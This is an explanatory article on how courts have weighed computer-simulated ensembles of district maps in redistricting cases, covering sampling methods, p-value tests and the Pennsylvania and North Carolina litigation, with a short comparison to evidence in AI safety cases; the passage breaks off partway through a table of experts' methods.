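# Statistical Evidence in Redistricting Cases and Its Lessons for AI Safety Evidence

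## What does a redistricting case decide, and why compare it with AI safety evidence?

Redistricting is the redrawing of electoral district boundaries. In the United States it normally follows the census every ten years, and voters who believe a new map is unlawful can sue to block it. Since about 2016, much of the evidence in these lawsuits has come from statisticians and political scientists, who program a computer to draw thousands or even millions of maps under stated rules (an *ensemble*) and check whether the real map looks unusual beside them. Judges, most of whom have no training in statistics, have had to decide how far to trust this work, and they have explained their decisions at length in published opinions. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give regulators and courts similar evidence when they argue that a system is safe. Few judges have ruled on that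 evidence so far, so the redistricting opinions are useful for seeing how non-specialists handle evidence of this kind.

### Who draws the lines, and what the lines do

Each member of the House of Representatives represents one district, and usually the candidate with the most votes there takes the seat. The 44 states with more than one House seat need district lines, and they must redraw them because people move. After the 2020 census, one South Carolina district had 87,689 residents too many and its neighbor had 84,741 too few, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024). Equal population is the first requirement. Other common criteria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Redistricting Commissions for Congressional Districts* (2026), are that a district be in one piece, reasonably compact and respectful of town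 boundaries, and, in some states, that it not favor a party or an incumbent.

In most states, politicians apply these criteria. Pew Research Center's *U.S. stands out globally in how it draws legislative districts* (2025) counted 25 states where the legislature alone draws the map, nine where a commission does, and ten where they share the job. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 commission states, probably because it includes New York and Virginia, which Pew counts as shared. Of the 107 democracies Pew examined, only the Federated States of Micronesia has the same arrangement as the United States. Courts also draw maps, usually when the ordinary process breaks down or a judge has struck down the resulting map. In the round after the 2020 census, courts and independent commissions each drew about a fifth of congressional districts, according to the Brennan Center's *Who Controlled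 Redistricting in Every State*.

The ten-year cycle has recently broken down. In August 2025, at President Trump's urging, the Texas legislature replaced the map it had drawn four years earlier with one meant to win more Republican seats. California's voters approved a map to counter it that November. Voting Rights Lab's *An Emerging Trend* (2026) lists new maps, failed attempts or lawsuits in eighteen more states.

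A small example shows why redistricting matters. A hypothetical state has 50 voters, 20 for Party A and 30 for Party B, divided into five districts of ten. Each cell below gives A's votes, then B's.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | Seats for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 8–2 | 6–4 | 2–8 | 2–8 | 2–8 | 2 |
| Map 2 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 0 |
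| Map 3 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 1–9 | 1–9 | 3 |

The votes are the same in every row. In Map 2 the mapmaker *cracks* Party A's supporters, spreading them so thinly that they lose every district. In Map 3 the mapmaker *packs* eighteen of Party B's supporters into two districts, where they win by far more than they need, and cracks the remaining twelve across the other three. Party A then wins three of the five seats with 40 percent of the vote.

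Map 1 gives each party seats in proportion to its votes, but it is not a safe baseline for judging the other maps, because where voters live also affects how many seats each party wins. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his separate opinion in *Alexander* that Democrats tend to cluster in cities, so a mapmaker who wants only compact districts may draw some that look packed. To call a map manipulated, a court needs some idea of what an unmanipulated map of the same state would look like, and ensembles are meant to provide that.

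### Three claims against a map

A *partisan gerrymander* is a map drawn to give one party more seats than it would otherwise win. Federal judges will not hear this claim because the Supreme Court held in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) that the Constitution supplies no legal standard for deciding how much partisan advantage is too much. Challengers can still sue in state court under state constitutions. In Utah, one such case ended in November 2025 when a state judge adopted the challengers' map. In Wisconsin, judges dismissed two partisan gerrymandering cases in spring 2026, and as of August the state supreme court planned to take up both.

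A *racial gerrymander* is a map in which race was the main reason for where the lines were drawn. The legal wrong is sorting voters by race, so challengers need not show that any group lost voting power. The claim rests on the federal Constitution. For congressional maps, a panel of three federal judges hears it, and the losing side can appeal directly to the Supreme Court. If the challengers prove their claim, the state can keep its map only by showing that its use of race was necessary to serve a compelling public interest, and states rarely succeed.

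*Vote dilution* means drawing district lines so that a minority group has less chance than others to elect the candidates it prefers. To win under the Constitution, challengers must prove that the state both intended the dilution and achieved it. For decades it was easier to sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), challengers did not have to prove motive. They had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonable district, that its members voted alike, and that the white majority usually voted together to defeat their candidates. They then had to persuade the judge that, all things considered, the political process was not equally open to the minority.

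The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in April with *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). A Section 2 challenger now needs evidence supporting a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The challenger's analysis of voting patterns must control for party. The challenger must also draw any example map without considering race, and the map must still meet the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proving such a racial motive is "nearly impossible" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, 2026).

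The Louisiana litigation shows how the two federal claims can conflict. The state's 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six. Black voters sued under Section 2, and a single federal judge held that the map probably diluted their votes. That case went on appeal to the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court. The legislature responded to the ruling by drawing a second majority-Black district. A different group of voters then sued before a three-judge panel, alleging that the new map was a racial gerrymander, and won there and then in the Supreme Court.

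This is hard to prove because race and party overlap. At least 90 percent of Black voters in South Carolina chose the Democratic candidate in 2020. If ten of Party B's thirty supporters in Map 3 are Black and none of Party A's are, a mapmaker who packs Party B's supporters will very likely pack Black voters too. The finished lines may look the same whether the mapmaker sorted people by party, which federal courts allow, or by race, which they almost never allow. Challengers used to accuse mapmakers of partisan motives, but those motives are now the standard defense against claims of racial sorting.

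### Who must prove it, and whose findings stand

Because the evidence often fits both explanations, much depends on who bears the *burden of proof*, the duty to convince the decision maker. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is balanced. In a racial-gerrymandering case, the challengers bear it. If the state says it sought only partisan advantage, the challengers must rule that explanation out, and they lose if politics could explain the district as well as race could.

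The *presumption of good faith* also requires judges to read ambiguous evidence in the legislature's favor. In *Alexander*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for this: legislators, like judges, swear to uphold the Constitution; a finding of racial sorting is a grave accusation; and losing politicians might otherwise use lawsuits to win back what they lost in the legislature.

In that case, South Carolina's mapmaker moved about 193,000 residents between two districts, yet the Black share of the voting-age population in District 1 hardly changed, going from 16.56 to 16.72 percent. The trial panel inferred that the state had been aiming at a racial target of about 17 percent. The Supreme Court looked at other maps in the record, where versions of the district at about 17 percent leaned Republican, versions at 20 percent were a toss-up, and those between 21 and 24 percent leaned Democratic.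 A legislature that wanted a safe Republican seat would therefore have ended up near 17 percent even if it didn't care about race. The majority held that, given the presumption, the challengers lost on this point because they had not ruled out that possibility.

*Clear-error review* should work in the other direction, at least for challengers who have won at trial. Trial judges see the witnesses and examine the exhibits, so an appeal court normally accepts their findings of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Cooper v. Harris* (2017) that a finding that is plausible on the full record must stand even if another finding is equally or more plausible. Appeal judges may overturn a finding only when they are firmly convinced that the trial court made a mistake. But they owe no deference to a finding that rests on a misunderstanding of the law.

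That exception is where the presumption and the deference conflict. Suppose a trial court weighs two plausible accounts and concludes that race explains the map better. Under ordinary clear-error review the finding stands. But an appeal court can reply that, when both accounts are plausible, the law required the trial court to choose the innocent one. The finding then looks like a legal mistake, and the appeal court no longer has to defer to it. Kagan, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander*, objected that no precedent required trial judges to settle every plausible factual dispute in the state's favor, and that clear-error review should apply as usual despite the presumption. The majority answered that one cannot judge whether a finding was clearly wrong without considering how demanding a standard of proof the trial court had to apply.

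The majority's view has since prevailed in a case with a much fuller trial record. In 2025, after nine days of hearings with 23 witnesses, a three-judge panel in Texas ruled by a majority, in a 160-page opinion, that the state's new map was a racial gerrymander. The U.S. Supreme Court suspended that ruling within weeks in *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025). It said the panel had probably erred by reading ambiguous evidence against the legislature, and by failing to hold it heavily against the challengers that they had offered no alternative map meeting the state's partisan goals. The Court reversed the judgment outright in April 2026, with three justices dissenting, according to the docket for *No. 25-845* (2026). Challengers whose expert witness shows that race is the more likely explanation may therefore convince the trial judges and still lose the case, because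 the evidence has to rule out the partisan explanation.

### What this has to do with AI

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A *third-party audit* is an outsider's examination of a company's system or safety claims. A *numerical risk claim* quantifies a danger. For example, a company might state that releasing a model adds less than one chance in a thousand per year to the likelihood of a particular kind of attack.

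In both fields, the people who made the map or AI system know more about it than the people judging it. The Texas mapmaker's software came preloaded with racial data that he could view by pressing a key, but he testified that he had not looked at it. The trial panel did not believe him, but no judge had watched him work. Similarly, an AI company's staff know which tests they ran, which they dropped and how they trained the system, while a regulator may know only what the company chooses or is required to disclose.

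Experts in both fields use samples to infer something they can't observe directly. A redistricting expert samples maps that the legislature might have drawn and uses them to infer its motive. An AI evaluator samples a system's responses to test questions and uses them to predict how the system will behave once millions of people use it. In both cases the answer can shift with early choices, such as which rules the map-drawing program follows or which questions go into the test. A judge or regulator without specialist training will struggle to tell whether a choice was sensible or merely convenient. Either side can also hire experts to defend its choices and attack the other's. The challengers to South Carolina's map called four experts, and the state brought in its own to rebut them.

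The settings also differ, mainly in who has the burden of proof. Someone who challenges a map must prove that the legislature was at fault, and the court presumes that it acted in good faith. A company that submits a safety case has taken on the job of showing that its system is safe, so unresolved doubt should count against the company.

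## How do thousands of simulated maps show that a real map is unusual?

Experts compare a real map with an ensemble by using past votes to calculate how many seats each party would have won under every map. If the real map gives a party more seats than almost all the simulated ones, geography and the rules probably don't explain the extra seats on their own. A state with nine precincts is small enough to work through by hand.

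### A state with ten possible maps

Suppose the state is a three-by-three grid of cells with the same number of voters in each. It needs three districts, each made of three cells connected along their sides. Each district is then either a straight line or an L.

Three L's can't fill the square, so every map has at least one straight line. If that line is the middle row or column, the other two districts must be lines as well. If it runs along one of the four edges, it leaves a block of six cells, which can be split into two lines in one way or into two L's in two ways. That makes eight maps with one line and two L's, plus the map of three rows and the map of three columns.

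Party A's voters fill the top two rows and Party B's fill the bottom row, so A has two thirds of the vote.

| Kind of map | Number of maps | Seats for A |
|---|---|---|
| Three columns | 1 | 3 |
| Three rows | 1 | 2 |
| One line along an edge and two L's | 8 | 2 |

In the map of three columns, A holds two of the three cells in every district and wins all the seats. In each of the other nine maps, at least two of B's cells fall in the same district, and B wins that district. If the legislature enacted the columns, it chose the only one of the ten maps in which B wins no seats.

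If districts must also be straight lines, only the rows and the columns remain, and one of those two maps is a sweep. The same map has gone from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, although neither its lines nor the voters have changed. Each figure is correct under its own rules. Calling a map a "one in ten" outlier therefore means little unless we know which rules the expert used and whether the mapmaker followed the same ones. This is why it mattered in *Alexander* that the challengers' simulations left out the legislature's partisan aim.

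### From nine cells to nine thousand precincts

Experts represent a real state as a graph, a network in which each voting precinct is a point and a link joins every two precincts that share a border. Precincts are the usual building blocks because they are the smallest units for which states report election results, as Clelland, Bossenbroek and colleagues explain in *Compactness Statistics for Spanning Tree Recombination* (2021). Most states have five to ten thousand of them. A map assigns every precinct to a district.

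The expert next has to rewrite the rules as tests that a computer can run. One rule is equal population. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2024), many states balance congressional districts to within one person, while courts usually accept state legislative maps if the largest and smallest districts differ by less than 10 percent. Districts built from whole precincts can't be balanced to within one person, because precincts are too big. *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019) argues that a tolerance of 1 percent still gives a fair comparison, because a mapmaker can usually remove the remaining differences with small changes that don't affect the map's other features.

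Other rules leave more to the expert's judgment. Districts must be in one piece, but someone has to decide whether two precincts on opposite banks of a river count as touching. Most states want compact districts, but very few define "compact." County rules also vary. Ohio's constitution specifies how many of its 88 counties a congressional map may split and how often, Texas tells mapmakers to keep counties whole where possible, and Delaware and Illinois have no county rule. *Models, Race, and the Law* (Duchin and Spencer, 2021) criticizes a study of 19 states for applying the same strong county rule to all of them. The easiest rules to program are those that forbid the mapmaker to consider something, such as party, because the expert can leave out that data.

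No computer can list all the maps that pass. For example, Minnesota requires each state senate district to consist of two state house districts, and DeFord and colleagues report that just pairing up the existing house districts allows more than six billion billion senate maps. So the expert has to take a sample, which is only informative if one knows how likely each map was to be included. Duchin and Spencer compare a sample without that information to a poll of one's Facebook friends.

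So the expert needs a *target distribution*, which specifies how often each valid map should appear. Giving every valid map the same chance works badly because there are far more ways to draw winding districts than compact ones. Nearly every map in the sample would look unlike anything a person would draw. Sampling this way is also computationally intractable in general.

The usual solution relies on *spanning trees*. A spanning tree of a district is a set of links that connects all its precincts without forming a loop. Four cells in a row have one spanning tree. Four cells in a square have four, because removing any one of the square's four links leaves a tree. Compact shapes have many more trees than thin ones, so weighting maps by their number of trees favors compact districts. McCartan and Imai, in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans* (2020),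 write the target in this form:

$$\pi(\xi) \propto e^{-J(\xi)} \prod_{k} \tau(G_k)^{\rho}$$

Here $\xi$ is a map that meets the population and contiguity rules, $G_k$ is its $k$-th district, and $\tau(G_k)$ is the number of spanning trees in that district. $\rho$ sets how much compactness counts, and $J$ is a penalty for anything else the expert wants to discourage, such as splitting counties. With $\rho = 0$ and no penalty, every valid map is equally likely.

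The weighting is very strong. DeFord and colleagues compared a tidy and a snaky way of cutting a 50 by 50 grid in half, and found that the tidy one had more than $10^{900}$ times as many trees. No law prescribes this weighting. Most experts set $\rho$ to 1, but O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan, in *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (2026), say this value is special only because it is convenient for computation. They also advise checking the compactness of the simulated maps with other measures.

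### Recombination, step by step

Early samplers changed one precinct at a time. This method, called Flip, picks a precinct on the border between two districts and moves it across. In the nine-cell state it can't move at all, since shifting one cell leaves one district with four cells and another with two. On real maps it does move, but slowly. Recombination, or ReCom, redraws two whole districts at once:

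1. Start from any valid map.
2. Pick two neighboring districts at random, favoring pairs with a long shared border, and merge them.
3. Draw a random spanning tree on the merged region.
4. Look for a link in the tree whose removal would leave two parts of nearly equal population. If there is none, draw another tree.
5. Cut that link, choosing at random if several would do. The two parts become the new districts.
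6. Record the new map and go back to step 2.

In the nine-cell state, suppose the program starts from the three columns and merges the left two. The merged block of six cells has 15 spanning trees. Nine of them have a link that, when cut, splits the block into two districts of three cells. Three of these trees give back the two columns, three give one pair of L's, and three give the other pair. The remaining six trees have no such link, so the program draws another tree. It therefore stays at the columns with probability one third and moves to a map with L's with probability two thirds. Three steps are enough to get from the columns to the rows. Over a long run, the program visits all ten maps equally often, because a district of three cells has one spanning tree whatever its shape.

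A sequence like this, in which the next map depends only on the current one, is a *Markov chain*. If the chain runs long enough, the starting map stops mattering, and the share of time the chain spends at each map settles to a fixed value. Statisticians then say the chain has *mixed*, and call those fixed shares its *stationary distribution*.

ReCom appears to mix much faster than Flip because each step erases the whole border between two districts. DeFord and colleagues tested both on a 100 by 100 grid with ten districts. They gave a party 40 percent of the cells, first as a band of rows and then as a band of columns. Rotating the voters 90 degrees shouldn't change how many seats the party typically wins. But after a million Flip steps from a map of ten stripes, the party almost always won four seats in one case and none in the other. After 10,000 ReCom steps, it won three to five in both.

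Nobody has an exact formula for the original ReCom's stationary distribution on real maps, and it only approximates the spanning-tree target. *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions* (Cannon, Duchin and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a version that sometimes rejects a proposed map. The rejections make the chain *reversible*, meaning that in the long run it goes from any map P to any map Q as often as from Q to P. This version converges exactly to the distribution in which a map's weight is the product of its districts' tree counts.

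### Sequential Monte Carlo

McCartan and Imai's method, sequential Monte Carlo, builds maps from scratch. The program starts with, say, 10,000 blank copies of the state. In each copy, it draws a spanning tree over the whole territory and cuts off one district, throwing out attempts that miss the population limits. It then weights each partial map and draws a new set of 10,000 in proportion to the weights, so some partial maps are copied and others dropped. It repeats these steps on the remaining territory until every map is complete.

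Without the weights, this procedure would produce some maps too often. In the nine-cell state, the program can build the map of three rows in only four orders, because cutting off the middle row first would disconnect the top and bottom rows. It can build a map with two L's in six orders, because each district touches both of the others, so maps with two L's would turn up too often.

Because the program builds many maps side by side, the result doesn't depend on a starting map. But the copying means that when there are many districts, most of the finished maps can descend from a few early ones, which leaves little variety. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that at ordinary sample sizes the original method often works poorly above about 25 districts. Their 2026 version adds merge-and-split steps like ReCom's between the cuts and can handle the 203 districts of the Pennsylvania House of Representatives.

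### Can the sample be trusted?

Experts very rarely prove how long a chain needs to run on a real state, so they rely on checks instead. The most common is to run the procedure several times and see whether the results agree. McWhorter and DeFord did this in *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025), a study of New Hampshire's maps. They started chains from eleven different maps, including the real one, and measured how far apart the resulting distributions were. They also measured how many steps a chain took before its current map had little to do with its earlier ones.

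Many studies report a statistic called $\hat{R}$ (R-hat), which compares how much results differ between runs with how much they vary within each run. A value near 1 means that the runs agree. O'Sullivan and colleagues treat anything above 1.05 as a warning. For Pennsylvania they did 16 runs of 10,000 maps each and calculated $\hat{R}$ for 9,623 measurements. All the values were below 1.05, and 96.6 percent were below a stricter limit of 1.01. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (2026) uses a similar procedure with four independent runs and 20,000 maps. It also reports the total variation distance between each pair of runs, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two runs give to the same event.

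Agreement has to hold for the measurement the expert uses. When O'Sullivan and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 1 to 1.065 to make their Pennsylvania sampler draw slightly more compact maps, the number of Democratic seats still passed easily, but about 15 percent of the other measurements failed, with values as high as 1.32. The runs also took more than three times as long.

Another check is to run the program on a map small enough for a computer to list every valid plan, then compare the sample with the full list. McCartan and Imai did this, as did O'Sullivan and colleagues. This check can expose a faulty program, but a program that passes on a small map may still fail on a large one.

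None of these checks is proof, because several runs could agree with each other while all missing the same region of possible maps. McCartan and Imai say that diagnostics "can never prove that an algorithm is working correctly". This is still a concern. *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026) examines whether ReCom can get stuck with a merged region that almost no random tree splits evenly. *Towards stratified sampling for redistricting plans* (2026) reports that even newer samplers, such as the one introduced in *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (2025), may converge slowly on some measures.

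Passing every check would show only that the sample matches its target distribution. In the nine-cell state, a perfect sampler would give 1 in 10 under one set of rules and 1 in 2 under the other, with an $\hat{R}$ of 1 in both cases.

### Scoring the maps and placing the real one

To score a map, the expert adds up the precinct votes from a past election by district and counts the seats each party would have won. The expert uses the same votes for every map, so only the district lines change. Experts prefer statewide races, such as president or governor, because voters across the state chose between the same candidates.

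An expert who scores maps with only one election can get a different result by choosing a different one. In New Hampshire in 2020, the Republican candidate for governor won by more than 30 points while the Democratic candidate for president won by 7, so McWhorter and DeFord scored every map with eight different elections. The real map for the state's five-member Executive Council gave Republicans more seats than the ensemble typically did when scored with votes from close elections, but it was typical or helped Democrats when scored with votes from landslides.

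More complicated scores are more sensitive to the analyst's choices. Duchin and Spencer rechecked a published count of the Texas House districts in which minority voters could elect the candidates they preferred. The count depends on a statistical estimate of how each racial group voted. They changed four settings in the estimate, all to values they commonly saw in expert reports, and the count for the same real map rose from 34 of 150 districts to 51.

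O'Sullivan and colleagues compared the Pennsylvania House map that a commission adopted in 2022 with simulated maps. The simulated maps had to keep district populations within 5 percent of the average, and the program limited splits of the state's 67 counties and 1,083 municipalities. The researchers scored each map using average votes from several statewide elections. The simulated maps gave Democrats about 101 of the 203 seats on average, and 95 percent of them gave between 97 and 104. The real map gave 105. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the real map were a random draw from the target, was 0.043.

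That is only just unusual, but the real map differed more from the simulated maps in its number of competitive districts. It had 25 districts in which the Democratic vote share was between 45 and 55 percent, while the simulated maps averaged about 43. Fewer than one simulated map in ten thousand had so few. Democrats also did better in some of these districts than the simulations would suggest.

The real map was also more compact than 98.6 percent of the simulated ones, so the simulated maps are not fully comparable to it. The partisan result held when the researchers varied the compactness setting slightly. They did not account for shifts in voting between elections or for the Voting Rights Act, and they call the analysis illustrative.

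An ensemble gives a range of ordinary outcomes, but that doesn't mean a map should fall in the middle of it. Duchin and Spencer criticize researchers who treat the median as the correct number of seats. The range may not include a proportional result either. Clelland and colleagues cite a study of Massachusetts, where Republicans often win 30 to 40 percent of the vote, but their voters are spread so evenly that any possible map would elect Democrats to all nine House seats.

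### A test for chains that haven't mixed

Everything so far depends on having a representative sample. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (2016), found a way to do without one. Start a reversible chain at the real map, let it walk for a fixed number of steps, and score every map it passes. Suppose the real map is among the most extreme fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the maps on its own walk. Then its p-value is at most

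$$p \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

If the real map is among the most extreme millionth of the maps in its walk, $\varepsilon$ is 0.000001 and the p-value is at most about 0.0014. The theorem holds no matter how slowly the chain mixes, and even if the chain can't reach some valid maps.

The proof is short in the simplest case, where the real map has the single most extreme score on a walk of $k$ steps. Let $q$ be the probability that this happens when the starting map is a random draw from the chain's stationary distribution.

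Because the chain is reversible, the part of such a walk before any middle position, read backwards, behaves just like the part after it. Both are random walks starting from the map at that position. That map is the most extreme in the whole walk if it is the most extreme in both parts, which has probability at least $q^2$.

This is true of all $k+1$ positions, but only one map on the walk can be the single most extreme. So $(k+1)q^2$ can't exceed 1, and $q$ is at most $1/\sqrt{k+1}$. The general version allows some other maps to be as extreme as the real one, which introduces the factor of 2.

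The square root is needed because we know so little about the chain. A walk may cover only a small neighborhood of the possible maps, and a map can look extreme in its neighborhood without being extreme overall. Chikina and colleagues give an example of a simple chain in which a randomly chosen starting point is the most extreme point on a million-step walk with probability about 0.0004. Treating that result as a one-in-a-million event would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 400.

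The researchers applied the test to Pennsylvania's congressional map, under which Republican candidates won 13 of the state's 18 seats in 2012 with 49 percent of the vote. They used four definitions of a compact map and two scores: the gap between the median and the mean of the districts' Democratic vote shares, and how much those shares varied from district to district. Each of the eight walks was about 1.1 trillion steps long, and the p-values ranged from about 0.0000008 to 0.0004. In one walk, the real map scored worse than all of the more than one trillion other maps.

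Even after a trillion steps, several districts had barely moved, so the chain was far from mixed. The theorem still gave valid p-values, so the test could show that a map was unusual, but the researchers couldn't say how many seats a typical Pennsylvania map would give each party.

The original ReCom isn't reversible, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Chikina and colleagues used a version of Flip that gives all valid maps equal weight. The expert must also choose the score without looking for one that makes the real map stand out. If an expert tries twenty scores and reports the most striking, the chance of a false alarm is much higher than the p-value.

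### Why the p-value is not the probability that the map was rigged

A p-value of 0.0014 is the probability of seeing such an extreme score if the map were a random draw. It does not mean that there is a 99.86 percent chance that someone rigged the map, because that chance also depends on how common rigged maps are.

If ten of 10,000 maps are rigged and the rest are random draws, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.0014 would flag about 14 of the random maps. Even if it also flagged all ten rigged maps, only 10 of the 24 flagged maps, or 42 percent, would be rigged. If half of the 10,000 were rigged, nearly every flagged map would be rigged.

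The test also assumes a random draw, but no legislature chooses its map that way. A very small p-value is good evidence that the map is not a random draw from the expert's set of valid maps. But the mapmaker might have departed from a random draw to help a party, protect incumbents, keep old districts together, or follow a rule the expert left out. In the nine-cell state, a legislature that just liked vertical stripes would have produced the same sweep as one that wanted to shut out Party B.

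### How often does the test catch a rigged map?

The p-value limits false alarms but doesn't measure how many rigged maps the test would miss. The share of rigged maps the test catches is its statistical *power*. The first study to measure power by experiment appeared in 2025, several years after courts began hearing evidence based on the test.

The study examined a later version of the test. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden had developed it with the mathematician Jonathan Mattingly in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (2019). It starts $m$ separate walks from the real map and counts the number $\rho$ on which that map is among the most extreme fraction $\varepsilon$. (This $\rho$ has nothing to do with the compactness setting.) The p-value is then at most

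$$\exp\left(-\min\left(\frac{r^2\sqrt{\alpha/2\varepsilon}}{3m},\ \frac{r}{3}\right)\right), \quad \text{where } r = \rho - m\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\alpha}$$

Under this test, a map counts as an outlier if at most a fraction $\alpha$ of valid maps stand out from their neighbors at least as reliably as it does.

Clark, Glenn and colleagues, in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025), rigged maps and tried to detect them. They used North Carolina's congressional districts and the votes from the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. Their programs made thousands of random changes, favoring those that raised one of five measures of partisan advantage for a chosen party. For each combination of measure, party and election, they drew 100 rigged maps at random and ran the test on them, using the same measure as the score. Their main results come from 32 walks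 of 200,000 steps, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and $\alpha$ at 0.05. With these settings, the formula flags a map if it is an outlier on at least 16 of the 32 walks.

| Measure | What it captures | Share of rigged maps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan Gini | How differently the map treats the two parties, averaged over all possible vote shares | 98% |
| Efficiency gap | The difference between the parties' wasted votes | 76% |
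| Mean–median | The gap between a party's mean and median district vote share | 62% |
| Safe seats | The number of districts a party is very unlikely to lose | 10% |
| Partisan bias | The seats above half that a party would win with half the vote | 0.5% |

The choice of measure mattered far more than any other factor. Overall, the test caught about half the rigged maps, regardless of which party they favored or which election supplied the votes. Longer walks made little difference once they were well beyond 1,000 steps. The test flagged no unrigged maps except with the efficiency gap, where it flagged 2 percent, well below the 5 percent false-alarm rate it allows.

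Clark and colleagues suggest that the test does badly on safe seats and partisan bias because those measures can take only a few values. North Carolina had 13 districts, so a rigged map with ten safe seats has many neighboring maps that also have ten. Their program counts a walk against a map only if the map scores strictly higher than about 99.9 percent of the others on the walk, so ties favor the map. Chikina and colleagues had already advised in their original paper against using the number of seats as a score, because shifting one seat takes many small changes to the map.

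A mapmaker who cares about safe seats, as most parties do, could therefore rig maps that this test misses nine times out of ten when the expert scores them by safe seats. Another score might catch the same maps, but Clark and colleagues tried each measure only on maps rigged for that measure. Real gerrymanders may also be harder to detect, since the study's maps were far more lopsided than real ones. Some had an efficiency gap of 25 percent or more, while the measure's creators had suggested flagging anything above 8 percent.

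## Why did simulated maps persuade state courts but not the US Supreme Court?

A court can strike down a map only if the map breaks a legal rule, so even an extreme outlier can be lawful. The partisan gerrymandering cases of 2018 to 2023 depended mostly on whether the judges thought they had such a rule. Trial judges usually believed the simulations, and Cianfarani and Cohen note that ensembles have done better with them than with the U.S. Supreme Court. Courts in Pennsylvania and North Carolina found a rule in their state constitutions and threw out maps, but the Supreme Court found none in the federal Constitution.

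The Supreme Court had left open for 15 years whether federal courts could decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), four justices wanted to close the federal courts to these claims for good. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that nobody had proposed a workable standard, but he hoped someone would. Researchers who could measure how far a map departed from an ordinary one therefore had a reason to bring their work to court.

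### Pennsylvania: one set of findings, two results

Republicans won the same 13 of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional seats in 2012, 2014 and 2016 under the map that Chikina and colleagues tested. In 2017, eighteen Democratic voters, one from each district, sued under the state constitution, which requires elections to be "free and equal." The state supreme court took over the case and asked a lower-court judge, Kevin Brobson, to hold a trial and report his findings. Its opinion, *League of Women Voters of PA v. Pennsylvania* (2018), describes the evidence in detail.

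Jowei Chen, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, programmed a computer to draw 500 maps under the state's traditional criteria: equal population, contiguity, compactness, and no unnecessary splits of counties or municipalities. He scored them with precinct votes from six statewide elections in 2008 and 2010. No simulated map gave Republicans more than 10 seats, while the real one gave them 13. The real map also split 28 counties, while no simulated map split more than 16, and it was less compact than all 500.

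Chen then checked whether lawful aims could account for the difference. He drew another 500 maps that kept 17 incumbents in separate districts, and again none had more than 10 Republican seats. In the real map, 56.8 percent of voting-age residents in one Philadelphia district were Black. Of Chen's 1,000 maps, 259 had a district where that share was at least as high, and none of those maps produced a 13–5 split. He agreed that geography helped Republicans a little. But in the real map, the Republican vote share in the median district was 5.9 points above the party's average across districts. In the first 500 simulated maps, this gap was usually under 3 points and never more than 4.

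The mathematician Wesley Pegden applied the random-walk test he had developed with Chikina and Frieze. He found that 99.999999 percent of the maps on a walk of about a trillion steps were less biased than the one the legislature passed.

The legislators called two experts in reply. One of them, Wendy Tam Cho, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, argued that Chen's program picked a starting district at random but then followed a fixed course, so its output could not support statements about probability. This is a serious statistical objection, because without those probabilities Chen's "99.9 percent statistical certainty" describes only what his own program tends to do. But Cho had not examined Chen's or Pegden's code, and both men testified that she had misunderstood their methods. Brobson rejected her criticism of the algorithms but accepted her point that Pegden had left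 out municipal boundaries and the protection of incumbents.

Nolan McCarty of Princeton used an index based on presidential elections and found no Republican advantage. By his measure, Democrats should have been winning eight seats, and he attributed their losses to factors like weak candidates and campaign spending. Brobson found this unconvincing, partly because Chen's method of classifying districts had matched the winner in all 54 congressional races held under the map.

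Brobson sided with the challengers on the facts but recommended upholding the map. Courts had said that a legislature may pursue some partisan advantage, and he thought the challengers had not offered a workable way to tell how much was too much.

The state supreme court accepted his findings but reached the opposite result. The Federalist Society's *League of Women Voters v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2018) reports that the vote was five to two along party lines. The majority held that every congressional map must at least meet the traditional criteria. Under its ruling, a map that subordinates those criteria to partisan advantage is unlawful, and challengers need not prove that this was intentional.

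This rule suited Chen's evidence, which the court called "perhaps the most compelling" in the case. His simulations showed how compact a Pennsylvania map could be and how few counties it needed to split, and the real map did far worse on both measures. The justices did not have to decide how many Republican seats would be too many. They treated the 13–5 split as further proof that the mapmakers had sought partisan advantage.

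A careful mapmaker might get around the rule by drawing tidy districts that still favor one party. The majority anticipated this and left the question for a future case.

### North Carolina: three methods and a dead man's files

In *Common Cause v. Lewis* (2019), plaintiffs challenged North Carolina's 2017 state legislative maps in Wake County Superior Court. Three experts each used a different method to simulate alternatives to these maps, and the three-judge panel described the experts' work at length in its decision.

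| Expert | How he built the comparison set | Result for the real maps |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1,000 maps per chamber. The program kept a random change only if it improved compactness and splits on balance. | 42 Democratic-leaning House districts, against 43 or more in every simulated map. 18 in the Senate, against 19 to 21. |
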